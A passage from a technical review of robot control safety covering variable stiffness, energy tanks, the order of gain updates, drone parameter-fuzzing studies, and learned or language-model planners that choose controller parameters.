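The first term is the work done by the outside force, and the second is the energy that damping removes. With constant stiffness, these are the only terms, and the arm can never give out more than the sum of the energy it started with and the energy it received. Engineers call such a system passive, and passivity is the usual basis for arguing that a robot is safe to touch. The third term invalidates this argument, because the motors add energy that no outside force supplied whenever the stiffness rises while the arm is away from its target.

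Suppose a planner raises the stiffness from 200 to 1,000 N/m while a person or an object holds the arm 0.1 m from its target. The spring's energy rises from 1 J to 5 J, and the extra 4 J is enough to move 4 kg at 1.4 m/s. If a 4 kg arm hit someone's chest at that speed, it would put about 3.6 J into the tissue, three times the 1.15 J at which the chest reaches its force limit in the collision example. Both stiffnesses may be safe when held constant, but the danger of switching between them depends on where the arm is at the time, since the same change adds no energy when the arm is at its target.

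Repeated changes can also add energy to an arm that touches nothing. If the planner stiffens the arm at the end of each swing and softens it as it passes the target, each stiffening adds energy and the softening removes none. With m = 4 kg and d = 10 N·s/m, the swings grow by about half every 0.3 seconds. Simulations in Kronander and Billard's *Stability Considerations for Variable Impedance Control* (2016) also became unstable without any contact, depending on how the stiffness and damping varied. Kronander and Billard say that roboticists often overlook this, because the standard proof of stability assumes constant values.

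Kronander and Billard's remedy is a condition that relates the stiffness and its rate of change to the damping. It does not involve the state, so a designer can check a planned stiffness profile before the robot moves. For a single axis with constant damping and no outside force, we can derive a condition of this kind from a slightly different measure of the motion:

V = ½m(x′ + (d/m)x)² + ½k·x².

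Differentiating it and substituting the equation of motion leaves only

V′ = −½(2(d/m)k − k′)·x².

V therefore never grows if k′ ≤ 2(d/m)k. For the 4 kg arm, the stiffness may rise by a factor of at most e⁵ per second, so going from 200 to 1,000 N/m must take at least 0.32 seconds. More damping would allow a faster rise, and the stiffness can fall at any rate.

Because the condition ignores the arm's state, it forbids a sudden change even when the arm is exactly at its target, where the change would be harmless. It also does not make the arm passive. If someone holds the arm 0.1 m from its target while the stiffness rises over 0.32 seconds, the spring still gains the full 4 J. The condition ensures that the arm's swings die out after the person lets go, but the first swing can be as hard as it would be after a sudden change.

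San-Miguel, Alenyà and Puig (2022), in *Automated Off-line Generation of Stable Variable Impedance Controllers According to Performance Specifications*, also do this work before the robot moves, by designing a controller for any rule that varies its parameters in response to outside signals, such as the force a person exerts. They represent the controller by its behaviour at the limits of its operating range. A planner can then change the parameters freely, but only if the controller was designed to allow it.

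### Energy tanks

*A Tank-Based Approach to Impedance Control with Variable Stiffness* (Ferraguti, Secchi and Fantuzzi, 2013) keeps the arm passive by limiting how much energy stiffness changes can add during operation. The controller tracks available energy in what the paper calls a tank. Damping fills the tank with the energy it removes from the motion, and raising the stiffness draws energy out. The tank cannot fall below a minimum level, so the controller never adds more energy than the tank held at the start plus what it has since collected. This guarantees passivity for any stiffness the planner requests. The team tested the method in simulation and then on a seven-joint arm in a mock surgical puncture, where the stiffness changes as the needle passes through different layers of tissue.

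*Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026), a study of a robot guide dog, sets out the rules of such a tank. The software first calculates how much energy the tank would hold at the next step. If this is below the minimum, the stiffness stays where it is, though damping can still add energy to the tank. The stored energy also has an upper limit. In the example of the displaced arm, a tank with 3 J available would let the stiffness rise from 200 to 800 N/m, but no further.

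The planner's requested setting can therefore be refused, possibly when the task most needs a stiff arm. *Input to State Stability of Variable Impedance Control for Robotic Manipulator* (2020) adds that Ferraguti and colleagues' method gives no specific way to choose the remaining parameters, such as the damping.

A full tank causes the opposite problem, because it permits a large and sudden change. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) reports a test in which the tank held more than its minimum, so the controller changed the stiffness instantly and the robot moved fast. The paper warns that stored energy could produce "quite violent and unexpected robot motions at a later point". Its alternative stores no energy and lets the stiffness rise only as fast as damping is removing energy at that moment. Without this protection, stiffness changes broke passivity in under 2% of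 time steps but added 1.75 J in total, compared with about 0.015 J with it.

The drawback was a delay. In one trial, the experimenters commanded a jump in stiffness while the robot was pressing against a hard surface. A robot that isn't moving loses no energy to damping, so the stiffness didn't change for two seconds, and then it rose gradually. A delay like this could cause a skill such as "press with force" to fail.

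*Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) keeps the tank but also limits how fast energy flows between the controller and the robot, because limiting the amount of energy stored is not enough. A tank with 4 J available would let the controller add 4 J to the displaced arm over one second, at 4 watts, or over a hundredth of a second, at 400 watts.

When stiffness differs by direction, a planner can also add energy by turning the stiff direction, without raising any stiffness value. *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (2026), which stiffens a robot along the direction of its task, shows that turning this direction changes the stored energy even if the robot stays still. Suppose an arm has an extra stiffness of 1,000 N/m along one axis and has been pushed 0.1 m perpendicular to that axis. The extra spring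 stores no energy, but if the planner turns the stiff axis by 90 degrees, it stores 5 J. A range check would not detect the change, because the extra stiffness is 1,000 N/m before and after. The paper counts energy added by stiffening against one tank shared by the robot's two stiffness channels, so that they cannot each use the full allowance.

A planner can avoid storing much of this energy by moving the setpoint first and raising the stiffness after the arm has arrived. Moving the setpoint by 0.1 m stores 5 J at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m but only 1 J at 200 N/m, and raising the stiffness after the arm has arrived adds almost no energy.

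### Which parameter should change first?

Order matters for gains too, because software that writes parameters one after another creates settings that the planner never chose. With a₁ = 0 and kd + a₂ = 0.5, the PID stability condition from the previous section, (kp + a₁)(kd + a₂) > ki, becomes 0.5·kp > ki. A planner wants to go from kp = 0.5, ki = 0.2 to kp = 2, ki = 0.8:

| Setting | kp | ki | 0.5·kp | Stable? |
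|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | yes |
| Halfway, if kp changes first | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | yes |
| Halfway, if ki changes first | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | no |
| End | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | yes |

The safe order depends on the direction of the change, so always writing kp first, or using any other fixed order, will be wrong in one direction. On the way back from the end to the start, ki has to change first, because lowering kp first produces the unstable setting in the third row.

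The harm depends on how long the halfway setting lasts. If time is in seconds, the oscillations it causes double in size about every 3.4 seconds, so a gap of a few milliseconds between the two writes would hardly matter. But if the second write is lost or rejected, the robot stays unstable until something corrects it. An ordinary ROS parameter request can leave a robot in this state.

*Stability of Bimodal Planar Switched Linear Systems* (2021) calculates how long a system with two state variables must spend in a stable setting to make up for a short stay in an unstable one. The PID example has three state variables, but comparing its growth and decay rates gives a rough estimate. Oscillations grow at an exponential rate of about 0.21 per second in the halfway setting and shrink at about 0.046 per second in the final setting, so each second in the halfway setting takes at least four or five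 seconds in the final one to undo.

Updating the parameters together removes the halfway setting. ROS's all-or-nothing request helps, but the controller also has to start using the new values in the same control cycle. If it reads the new kp at the beginning of one cycle and the new ki at the end of the next, it briefly runs with the new kp and the old ki.

Changing all the gains gradually can still take the system through unstable settings, so the path needs checking too. In the table's example, a straight ramp from start to end is stable throughout, because ki stays at 0.4 times kp. But a straight ramp from kp = 1, kd + a₂ = 1, ki = 0.9 to kp = 3, kd + a₂ = 3, ki = 8.5 is unstable partway. Both ends are stable, since 1 exceeds 0.9 and 9 exceeds 8.5, but at the midpoint kp(kd + a₂) is 4 and ki is 4.7, which is unstable. A slower ramp would keep the system in the unstable stretch for longer.

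Switching between two stable settings can produce a dangerous transient even when all the gains change at once, because the integral term carries past errors into the new setting. Suppose the controller in the table is holding a 1 kg mass exactly at its setpoint against a steady force of 1 N. With ki = 0.2, the accumulated error must be 5 for the integral term to supply the 1 N. When ki becomes 0.8, the same accumulated error produces 4 N, and the extra 3 N pushes the mass about 2 m from its setpoint before the controller brings it back.

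The skill can prevent this jump simply by multiplying each new error by ki before adding it to the running total, so that a change in ki affects only future errors. The integral term then stays at 1 N and the mass does not move. This does not work for kp, which acts like a stiffness. If the mass is 0.5 m from its setpoint when kp goes from 0.5 to 2, the proportional force jumps from 0.25 N to 1 N, and the change adds energy as it did for the displaced arm. The safety of the new setting therefore depends on the error at that moment, which a check of the gains alone does not include.

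## What have tests of drone software found?

Researchers have searched for dangerous parameter values in two popular open-source flight programs for drones, ArduPilot and PX4. Each program has hundreds of adjustable parameters, a published range for each one, and a simulator in which a crash does no damage. An operator can change many of the parameters during a flight, much as a planner changes the parameters of a skill.

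*RVFUZZER* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "range specification bug" for a published range that includes values which make the vehicle malfunction. The software enforces the range correctly, but the range is wrong. The paper contrasts this with a range implementation bug, where the software enforces the range incorrectly or not at all. A range specification bug can involve a value that is unsafe on its own or only in combination with others, so a count of these bugs is not a count of jointly unsafe settings.

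### Testing one parameter at a time

RVFuzzer is a fuzzer, a program that tests other software by running it on many inputs and checking for failures. It flies a simulated quadcopter along a course with sharp turns and compares the flight controller's target position for the drone with the drone's actual position. If the average gap over one leg of the course exceeds a threshold taken from normal flights, RVFuzzer counts a failure.

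It searches for each parameter's safe range by binary search, keeping every other parameter at its default. To find the upper limit, it first tries the value halfway between the default and the maximum. If the drone flies normally, it next tries the value halfway from there to the maximum, and if not, the value halfway back to the default. Ten flights locate the limit to within a thousandth of the distance searched.

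Kim and colleagues found 89 bugs, 87 of them new. Of the 89, 26 were range specification bugs, 6 in ArduPilot and 20 in PX4. The other 63 were range implementation bugs, which a working range check would have prevented. Nearly all of the 26 faulty ranges contained values that caused failures even with every other parameter at its default, so careful tests of one parameter at a time are enough to find those ranges.

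Binary search needs few flights because it assumes that once raising a parameter makes the drone unstable, raising it further never makes the drone stable again. Kim and colleagues justify this with the root locus, a standard plot of how a feedback loop's behaviour changes with its gain, because its curves approach straight lines. But the straight lines describe the curves only at very high gains, and at lower gains some loops become unstable and then stable again.

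Two later studies found exceptions to the assumption. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, applied the same binary search to an ArduPilot parameter that gives the position of an accelerometer. The value −2.5 passed, so the search skipped everything between −2.5 and the default of 0, but some values between −1 and 0 failed. Zhou, Liu and colleagues, in *UAVConfigFuzzer*, found a single bad value, 0, in the middle of the published range (−20 to 20) of a PX4 parameter that limits overall horizontal speed. Negative values leave a separate speed limit in force, and positive values replace it. A value of 0 replaces that limit with zero, so the drone gets stuck.

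Kim and colleagues also ran a second search in which each of the other parameters could take its default value or either end of its safe range from the first search. The unsafe part grew in 10 of the 26 faulty ranges. One of the largest changes was in PX4's limit on how fast the drone may pitch, which can be set as high as 1,800 degrees per second. With the other parameters at their defaults, every value from 6.7 upwards was safe. When two other pitch parameters were set high, every value above about 220 was unsafe, and the unsafe share of the range rose from 0.4% to 88.1%. High gains make the controller respond strongly to tiny errors, and a low rate limit restrains those responses. All three values had passed when tested alone, so this is a jointly unsafe setting in software used on real drones.

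Wind made more of some parameter ranges unsafe, so testing a range only in calm air does not show that it is safe in wind. Kim and colleagues found no unsafe value in calm air for ArduPilot's limit on how far the drone may lean. In strong wind, 13% of the range was unsafe because the limit kept the drone from leaning far enough to hold its course. For PX4's corresponding limit, the unsafe share rose from 0.4% in calm air to 9% in medium wind and 17% in strong wind.

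### Searching for bad combinations

Trying three values for every other parameter soon becomes impractical, because with 20 parameters the other 19 have more than a billion combinations. Han and colleagues therefore built LGDFuzzer, which replaces most of the simulated flights with predictions. They trained a neural network on about 308,000 log entries from stable simulated flights to predict the drone's next state from its recent states and its parameters. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most promising candidates, to search for settings with the largest predicted deviations. Finally, they tested the flagged settings in a simulator.

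They applied this to 20 ArduPilot parameters, mostly gains and speed limits. Of 46,500 settings, LGDFuzzer flagged 2,319, and the simulator confirmed 2,036 of them as bad:

| What happened | Settings |
|---|---|
| Potential thrust loss: the drone may be unable to reach the required state even at full power | 968 |
| The software refused the setting before take-off but accepted it in flight | 564 |
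| The drone strayed repeatedly more than 1.5 m from its course | 500 |
| The drone froze, moving less than 0.5 m in 15 seconds | 2 |
| The drone crashed | 2 |

Only two of the 2,036 confirmed settings crashed the simulated drone. The most common problem was that the motors had no power left to correct the drone's motion. This can cause a crash but may often not do so. Straying 1.5 m from the course is harmless over an open field but dangerous beside a building.

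The 564 settings in the second row would be the easiest to block. ArduPilot already has a check that rejects them, but it runs only before take-off, so a planner that changes parameters during a flight would bypass it. Running the same check on every change would block more than a quarter of the confirmed settings, without anyone having to work out new limits.

The simulator confirmed 88% of the flagged settings, but this does not show that the neural network was good at telling bad settings from good ones. Han and colleagues also tested the network on 1,500 settings with known outcomes, and it was right about 87% of the time. Based on the other scores they report, about 88% of those settings had the same outcome, so a program that always predicted that outcome would have done slightly better. The count of 2,036 bad settings does not depend on the network's accuracy, because the team simulated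 each of them.

Han and colleagues also confirmed 106 bad settings on real drones, which left their course or crashed. In one flight, the drone moved steadily away from its planned path. The operator switched it to landing mode by remote control, but it could not stabilise itself and kept drifting. A human ready to take over therefore cannot always recover the drone.

### How many bad settings do tested ranges still contain?

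Han and colleagues compared their method with RVFuzzer's on the six ArduPilot parameters that had range specification bugs in the earlier study. LGDFuzzer flagged 1,199 settings of these six parameters, and the simulator confirmed 714 as bad. The team then counted how many of the 1,199 fell inside the ranges that each method would allow:

| How the ranges were found | Tested settings inside | Bad | Good |
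|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter at a time | 1,175 | 699 | 476 |
| With the other parameters at their extremes | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| From LGDFuzzer's own results | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The ranges from one-at-a-time tests would have stopped only 15 of the 714 bad settings. LGDFuzzer picked these settings because it predicted they would fail, so the remaining 699 out of 1,175 should not be read as a general failure rate of 59%. A planner that picked settings for another purpose would choose bad ones at a different rate, which this experiment did not measure.

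Most of the 699 are probably jointly unsafe, since each of their values lies in a range that had passed when tested alone. But some may contain a value that is unsafe alone and was skipped by the binary search, as happened with the accelerometer position. The comparison is also less relevant to planners because three of the six parameters describe where accelerometers sit on the drone, which a planner would have no reason to change.

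The second row comes from RVFuzzer's search with the other parameters at their extremes. Han and colleagues searched inside these narrower ranges with LGDFuzzer and confirmed another 185 bad settings among the 727 it flagged. They say RVFuzzer missed these because it used only extreme values, which can miss failures at values in between. Testing only the corners of the box would be enough in the PID and collision examples, but these results suggest that it is not always enough for flight software.

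The third row is weaker evidence than it looks. The team chose these ranges to exclude the bad settings in the same data, so finding none inside is unsurprising. Only seven tested settings remained, too few to show that the ranges are safe.

Han and colleagues calculated 143 alternative sets of ranges for all 20 parameters. In each set, excluding a larger share of bad settings would mean covering fewer of the tested settings. A narrow set contained 28 tested settings, of which 1 was bad. A middle one contained 91, of which 29 were bad, and a wide one contained 236, of which 133 were bad. The narrow set lowers the top horizontal speed from 20 to 15.5 m/s and keeps only 27 of the 283 harmless settings that the neural network had flagged as suspicious. It may keep a larger share of ordinary settings.

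Some of the same researchers later built a similar tool, ICSEARCHER, and tried it on more than one flight program. More than 94% of the settings it reported made the drone unstable (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *Range specification bug detection in flight control systems through fuzzing*). This is again the share of warnings that were right, and it does not measure what share of all settings within bounds is unsafe.

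### Tracing the boundary between good and bad gains

RVFuzzer and LGDFuzzer both produce a separate range for each parameter, and these ranges together form a box. Wang and colleagues instead used RouthSearch to trace the boundary between good and bad combinations of the three PID gains. They started from the Routh-Hurwitz inequality and expected the real boundary to lie near it.

RouthSearch fixes kp and steps through the values of kd. At each step it raises or lowers ki until it reaches the boundary, then starts the next step from that value, since the next boundary point is usually nearby. It repeats this for each value of kp. If each gain has n values, the number of flights grows with n² instead of n³. The reduction matters because ArduPilot's ranges for the three gains contain about 6 million settings at a fine spacing, and a single simulated flight can take several minutes.

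Wang and colleagues tested RouthSearch in eight flight modes, four in ArduPilot and four in PX4. To check its answers, they simulated a coarser grid of settings in every mode, which took about 7,000 processor-hours. The table gives three of the modes and the average:

| Flight mode | Share of warnings that were right | Share of bad settings missed |
|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot, return to launch | 99.7% | 2.6% |
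| ArduPilot, zigzag | 91.8% | 31.2% |
| ArduPilot, circle | 74.0% | 16.9% |
| Average of all eight modes | 92.0% | 15.3% |

Wang and colleagues report the 92.0% in the last row as RouthSearch's accuracy. For a safety check, the missed settings matter more, because the check would let a planner use them. In zigzag mode, nearly a third of the bad settings would have passed. Wang and colleagues explain that low gains can leave the drone stable but too slow to reach its target, and the inequality does not account for speed. The false warnings in circle mode occurred because the program that judged each flight was too strict about small departures from a perfect circle.

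The coarse grid may also make the method look more accurate than it is. When the team tested every setting in return-to-launch mode, the share of bad settings missed rose from 2.6% to 6.7%.

The number of bad settings also differed between flight modes. In ArduPilot, Wang and colleagues counted 20,477 in circle mode and 36,584 in brake mode. Gains that suit one manoeuvre can therefore fail in another, so one list of approved gains may not work for every skill that uses the same controller.

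The researchers also compared RouthSearch with PGFuzz, an earlier fuzzer that changes parameters largely at random and checks each flight against rules drawn from the software's documentation. To make the comparison fair, they limited PGFuzz to the same gains and judged its flights by their own method. In 48 hours, RouthSearch found an average of 3,853 bad settings per flight mode, and PGFuzz found 449.

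The difference in counts exaggerates RouthSearch's advantage. Once RouthSearch has traced the boundary, it can list many neighbouring settings on the bad side, and thousands of them may fail for the same reason. The three software faults that Wang and colleagues describe are a better comparison. Two appear only with a bad combination of gains, and PGFuzz found neither in three attempts. The third appears when just one gain is too low, and PGFuzz found it in two of three attempts.

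One of the two combination faults affects ArduPilot's return-to-launch mode. All three gains were within the documented ranges, but kp was low and ki was high, a combination that can violate the Routh-Hurwitz inequality. The simulated drone circled its launch point but never got close enough for the software to begin the landing. ArduPilot's developers acknowledged the problem.

The other fault affects brake mode, which should stop the drone as quickly as possible. With a similar combination of gains, the drone kept circling instead of stopping, and the pilot could not stop it with the control sticks because brake mode ignores them. Braking to a stop is the usual fail-safe manoeuvre, so if a planner can change the gains it uses, a bad setting can disable the manoeuvre meant to protect against it. A designer can avoid this by giving the fail-safe manoeuvre its own fixed, tested gains.

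### Dependencies that the user guide leaves out

Zhou and colleagues searched PX4's source code for combinations of parameters before doing any flight tests. Their study is a registered report from February 2026, with preliminary results and a plan for further tests. They wrote a program that follows each parameter through the code and records where the software limits it or compares it with another parameter. The program found 16 pairs of parameters that depend on each other, but PX4's user guide mentions only 6 of those pairs.

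One missing pair is the cruise speed and the maximum speed. The code requires the cruise speed to be lower. When it is not, the drone flies backwards, makes erratic loops and cannot fly stably, according to a 2019 bug report that Zhou and colleagues cite. A range check on each speed would not detect the problem, but comparing the two speeds would.

This method finds only the dependencies that programmers wrote into the code as comparisons. A PID controller's code doesn't have to compare ki with the product of the other gains, because the inequality comes from the physics of the plant. The 16 pairs are therefore a minimum, and conditions on three parameters at once are especially likely to be missing.

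Zhou and colleagues then searched for bad values of 19 parameters, first one at a time and then together with the parameters they depend on. The second search gave narrower bounds for 5 of the 19 parameters (26.3%). A genetic algorithm like LGDFuzzer's narrowed the bounds for 17 (89.5%), but Zhou and colleagues consider this too cautious. When a setting fails, their version of the algorithm cannot identify which value caused the failure, so it also rules out harmless values.

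Their method runs only the part of PX4 that plans the drone's path, which takes 27 milliseconds per flight, compared with about 28 seconds in the simulator. But it assumes that the drone follows the planned path exactly, so it cannot detect gains that make the drone shake or overshoot. The team checked the results in the simulator and on a real quadcopter. These checks confirm the problems the method found but don't reveal those it missed. The team reports 14 parameters with bad values, and PX4's maintainers agreed that each needs either a software fix or clearer documentation.

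In *ADGFUZZ*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues use the source code to decide which inputs to test together. ArduPilot's software for multirotor drones has more than 4,000 parameters and simulation variables, which makes about 8 million pairs. ADGFuzz traces which variables feed into the same calculation, matches them to inputs with similar names, and varies those inputs as a group. This grouping is useful for testing combinations because it concentrates the tests on inputs that can affect each other. ADGFuzz found 87 bugs in three types of vehicle, 78 of them previously unknown. About half were memory overflows, which are ordinary programming errors, so the total is not a count of jointly unsafe settings.

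### Are published ranges limits or advice?

In the developers' defence, the published ranges for ArduPilot and PX4 have to cover vehicles of different sizes, weights and motor strengths. A gain that suits a heavy drone may make a light one shake. Zhou and colleagues also note that the ranges in the user guide are often recommendations based on flight experience rather than limits that the code enforces. A bad value inside a recommended range is not necessarily a bug.

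The bug counts may be too high, because Kim and colleagues tested only one model of quadcopter, and a setting that fails on it might work well on another vehicle. When the paper was published, the developers had confirmed only 8 of the 87 new bugs and fixed 7 of those. Kim and colleagues attributed the delay to the work of checking each bug on many vehicles and in many conditions, but some of the unconfirmed bugs may be values meant for a different drone.

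Differences between vehicles do not explain the bad combinations, though. On the same simulated quadcopter, the pitch-rate limit and the two pitch gains were safe one at a time but unsafe together. A cruise speed above the maximum speed makes no sense on any drone, so a guide for all vehicles could still include a warning against it.

Ranges meant as advice can also become limits unintentionally. Both programs provide their parameter lists in a machine-readable format, so a designer could load the published ranges straight into a planner as the limits for each parameter. If the developers mean the ranges as advice, the designer still has to find out which combinations are safe for the particular vehicle.

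### Has a bad combination caused an accident?

The studies of RVFuzzer, LGDFuzzer, RouthSearch and UAVConfigFuzzer document no accident in ordinary use that investigators traced to settings that were unsafe together. The failures they report occurred in simulations and in flights that the researchers arranged. Zhou and colleagues warn against very high values in the roll and pitch controllers and cite a 2023 forum thread about a crash, but such values could be unsafe on their own. The 2019 bug report about cruise speed describes a bad combination, but Zhou and colleagues mention erratic flight, not an accident.

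Such accidents may have happened without anyone identifying the cause. A flight log can show that every parameter was within its range when the drone crashed. To establish that the combination was at fault, an investigator would also have to test each value with the other parameters at their defaults, then test all the values together under the same conditions.

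## What changes when a learned model chooses the parameters?

A planner searches for settings that do well at its task, but this can lead it to the same dangerous combinations that the drone studies searched for deliberately, and far more often than random choice would.

### Why optimisation finds the bad corner

The mobile robot from the earlier example brakes at 2 m/s² and has 2 m clear ahead. If we draw the speed v and the replanning interval T at random from their ranges, about 9% of the pairs are unsafe. The unsafe pairs all lie near the corner of the box where v and T are both high.

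Now suppose the planner's objective penalizes travel time and each replan. Every metre takes 1/v seconds and 1/(vT) replans. Raising v lowers both numbers and raising T lowers the second, so the lowest-penalty setting in the box is v = 2, T = 1, however large each penalty is. The planner always chooses this setting, which needs 3 m of clear space, so with 2 m clear it fails every time instead of 9% of the time.

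The same thing happens whenever an objective keeps improving in one direction along each parameter, because the best setting in the box is then a corner. Not every corner is unsafe, but changes that make a robot faster or cheaper to run often use up its safety margin too. This can happen even when the unsafe region is small. The unstable wedge in the PID example was tiny, but a planner rewarded for high ki (which removes steady errors) and low kp and kd (which keep motor commands small) would choose the corner that contains it.

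The argument fails if the objective peaks inside the safe region. For example, if the robot's motors are most efficient at 1 m/s and energy use dominates the objective, the planner chooses v = 1 and T = 1, which needs only 1.25 m.

It also fails if the reward penalises collisions and the planner meets enough of them in training. Suppose a planner has to use one setting for every trial. It scores v + T points per trial and loses 10 points for a collision. In some trials an obstacle stands 2 m ahead, and in the rest the floor is clear:

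| v (m/s) | T (s) | Distance needed | Average score, no obstacles | Obstacle in 2% of trials | Obstacle in 10% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 m | 3.00 | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1.98 m | 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 m | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The planner learns to avoid the unsafe setting only if the obstacle appears in more than about 5% of training trials. If it appears in 2%, training includes collisions and the reward penalises them, but the unsafe setting still scores best. A penalty of 100 points would lower the threshold to about 0.5%. If the obstacle never appears in training, no penalty will change the planner's choice. A planner that can measure the clear distance can do better by using the fast setting only on open floor.

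Even with a sufficient penalty, the planner chooses a setting close to the limit. The best safe setting, to two decimal places, is in the second row of the table and leaves 2 cm to spare. If a slightly slippery floor reduces the braking deceleration from 2 to 1.9 m/s², the robot needs 2.03 m to stop at this setting and hits the obstacle.

### Stiffness and damping from a vision-language model

The optimisation argument applies most directly to planners that maximise a score. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, answers from a prompt containing instructions and examples. In *OmniVIC* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), such a model sets a robot arm's stiffness and damping for each of three axes about once a second. A controller that runs 1,000 times a second uses these six values.

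The prompt gives the model a permitted range, which for stiffness was 300 to 1,000 N/m on the real arm. It tells the model to use high values when the arm is moving freely and low values when the arm is touching something. It also includes five examples from a memory of earlier successes. The software picks examples with a similar instruction, the same phase of the task, and similar speeds and forces.

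Each example contains a complete setting, so unlike a range, it shows the model which stiffness and damping values worked together. But the model can still combine values from different examples. For comparison runs at constant stiffness, the team calculated the damping from the stiffness, which gives 24.5 N·s/m at 300 N/m and 44.7 N·s/m at 1,000 N/m. Using a stiffness of 1,000 N/m with a damping of 24.5 N·s/m would combine values from two separate runs. With these values, a 1 kg mass would overshoot its target by about 27%, compared with 4% if the damping were 44.7 N·s/m.

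A designer could prevent new combinations of parameters by applying a stored setting unchanged. The team tested a version that did this. The full system, in which the model adapts the stored examples, succeeded 1.59 times as often. The team explains that the stored examples often resembled the new contact but did not fully match it. Restricting a planner to combinations that have already worked can therefore make it much less useful.

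In simulation, the team ran ten tasks 50 times each and counted a run as a failure if the contact force exceeded 30 N for three steps in a row. OmniVIC succeeded in 61.4% of runs, compared with 27.0% for the default controller, which used a fixed stiffness of 150 N/m. On the real arm, OmniVIC closed a drawer gently in all five attempts. A constant stiffness of 1,000 N/m pushed too hard, and 300 N/m could not overcome the drawer's friction.

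The drawer test is a good reason to let a planner vary the stiffness, though five attempts are too few to establish a failure rate. The team does not report testing which combinations of in-range values are unsafe. They state without proof that the arm remains stable if the gains are bounded and filtered and the update rate is bounded. Bounds alone would not be enough, since raising the stiffness of a displaced arm adds energy even when the old and new values are both within range.

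Some of the same researchers later removed the planner's freedom to mismatch stiffness and damping. In *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model still suggests both, but the controller uses

K = α·K_suggested and D = 2 × 0.7 × √(K·M),

where M is the arm's effective mass. The factor α lies between 0.2 and 1 and falls when the measured force exceeds a threshold. The damping therefore always suits the stiffness, as it does in Berjaoui Tahmaz and colleagues' system, and a suggestion of 1,000 N/m can drop to 200 N/m during a hard contact. The formula does not limit how fast α can rise again, and going from 200 back to 1,000 N/m is the change that added 4 J to the displaced arm earlier.

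A separate vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements, controls where the arm goes. The stiffness model receives the current velocity in its prompt, but neither model chooses speed and stiffness together, so that combination could still be unsafe.

The team tested the adaptor on eight simulated contact tasks with three different movement models, again with a 30 N limit. The average success rate rose from 9.86% to 17.29%, so more than four in five attempts still failed. According to the team, the remaining failures came mostly from small misalignments or slips rather than excessive force. On a real arm, the force stayed within the limit while the robot pushed a 3 kg box and wiped a whiteboard.

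These tests compare the complete adaptor with each movement model's default controller, so they cannot separate the effect of the vision-language model's choices from the effects of the damping formula and the fast force response, both of which would work with any suggested stiffness. The team, like OmniVIC's, does not report testing combinations of values within the permitted ranges.

### Cost weights for a racing car

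Some planners adjust a controller's priorities instead of its gains. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short motion that minimises a weighted cost, carries out the first part and then plans again. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC*, Zarrouki, Thobani and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to set seven of the weights in this cost for a simulated racing car. Five penalise errors in sideways position, heading, speed and two kinds of acceleration, and the other two penalise fast steering and abrupt changes in acceleration.

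The network first produces an unrestricted number q for each weight. The formula

θ = ½(θ_max − θ_min)·tanh(q) + ½(θ_max + θ_min)

then maps it into that weight's range, because tanh always lies between −1 and 1. The seven ranges form a box. Zarrouki and colleagues found them by tuning the controller with fixed weights, separately for each of two car models. The ranges keep every weight positive and prevent numerical trouble in the optimisation.

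Separate ranges are a poor way to limit the car's behaviour, however. Multiplying all seven weights by the same number scales the whole cost function without changing which motion minimizes it, so only the ratios between weights matter. If two weights can each vary by a factor of 10, their ratio can vary by a factor of 100. The network could therefore keep every weight within its range and still produce a balance of priorities far from any the engineers found when tuning.

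A bad balance of weights does less harm here than a bad gain would, because the network cannot change the MPC's fixed constraints on the steering, the engine and brakes, and the grip of the tyres. The paper lists no constraint for the edge of the track, so keeping the car on the track depends partly on the weights. A high weight on speed and a low one on sideways position would make the MPC favour keeping up speed through a bend over following the line.

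The network maximises a score, so the optimisation argument applies to it. But its training also meets the second condition under which the argument can fail. The reward penalises leaving the racing line and harsh control, and a training run ends with a penalty after repeated track departures or optimisation failures. Zarrouki and colleagues trained the network only in simulation because exploring a real racing car's limits would be unsafe and costly, so it could learn only from accidents that the simulator reproduces.

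An optimiser can also exploit mistakes in its model. Zarrouki and colleagues guided training with the MPC solver's calculation of how a small change in each weight would alter the planned motion. The network then matched the best score of standard training with up to 70.6% fewer samples. However, the solver's model of the car is cruder than the simulator (it leaves out, for example, how braking and cornering compete for a tyre's grip), so weights that look good in the plan can perform badly on the track. To limit this risk, the team used the solver's calculation only as guidance and kept the score from the simulated drive as the objective.

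### Language models that tune gains

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as assistants that help engineers design controllers. In that role, a bad combination of gains is easier to catch because the engineer can test the proposed gains together before the robot uses them. There is less opportunity to do this when a language model changes the gains while the robot is running.

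*Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey by Du and Chan (2026), describes the language model as a slow supervisor that returns a list of parameters θ, which can include setpoints, limits and gains. A fast controller uses these values until the next answer arrives. Du and Chan write a faulty answer as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal choice and δ is the error. If the controller's command changes by at most L times the size of δ, for some constant L, a bounded error acts on the robot like a bounded disturbance. A controller that tolerates such disturbances would then keep the robot close to its intended motion.

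Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", and identify the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The template suits setpoints better than gains. With the simple controller u = K(r − x), an error Δr in the setpoint changes the command by K·Δr, wherever the robot is. An error ΔK in the gain changes it by ΔK·(r − x), which grows as the robot gets further from its setpoint. For gains, the constant L therefore exists only if something else already keeps the robot near its setpoint. Without that, small gain errors can be dangerous. In the spinning satellite example, errors of 10% in opposite directions in the two gains were enough to make the satellite unstable.

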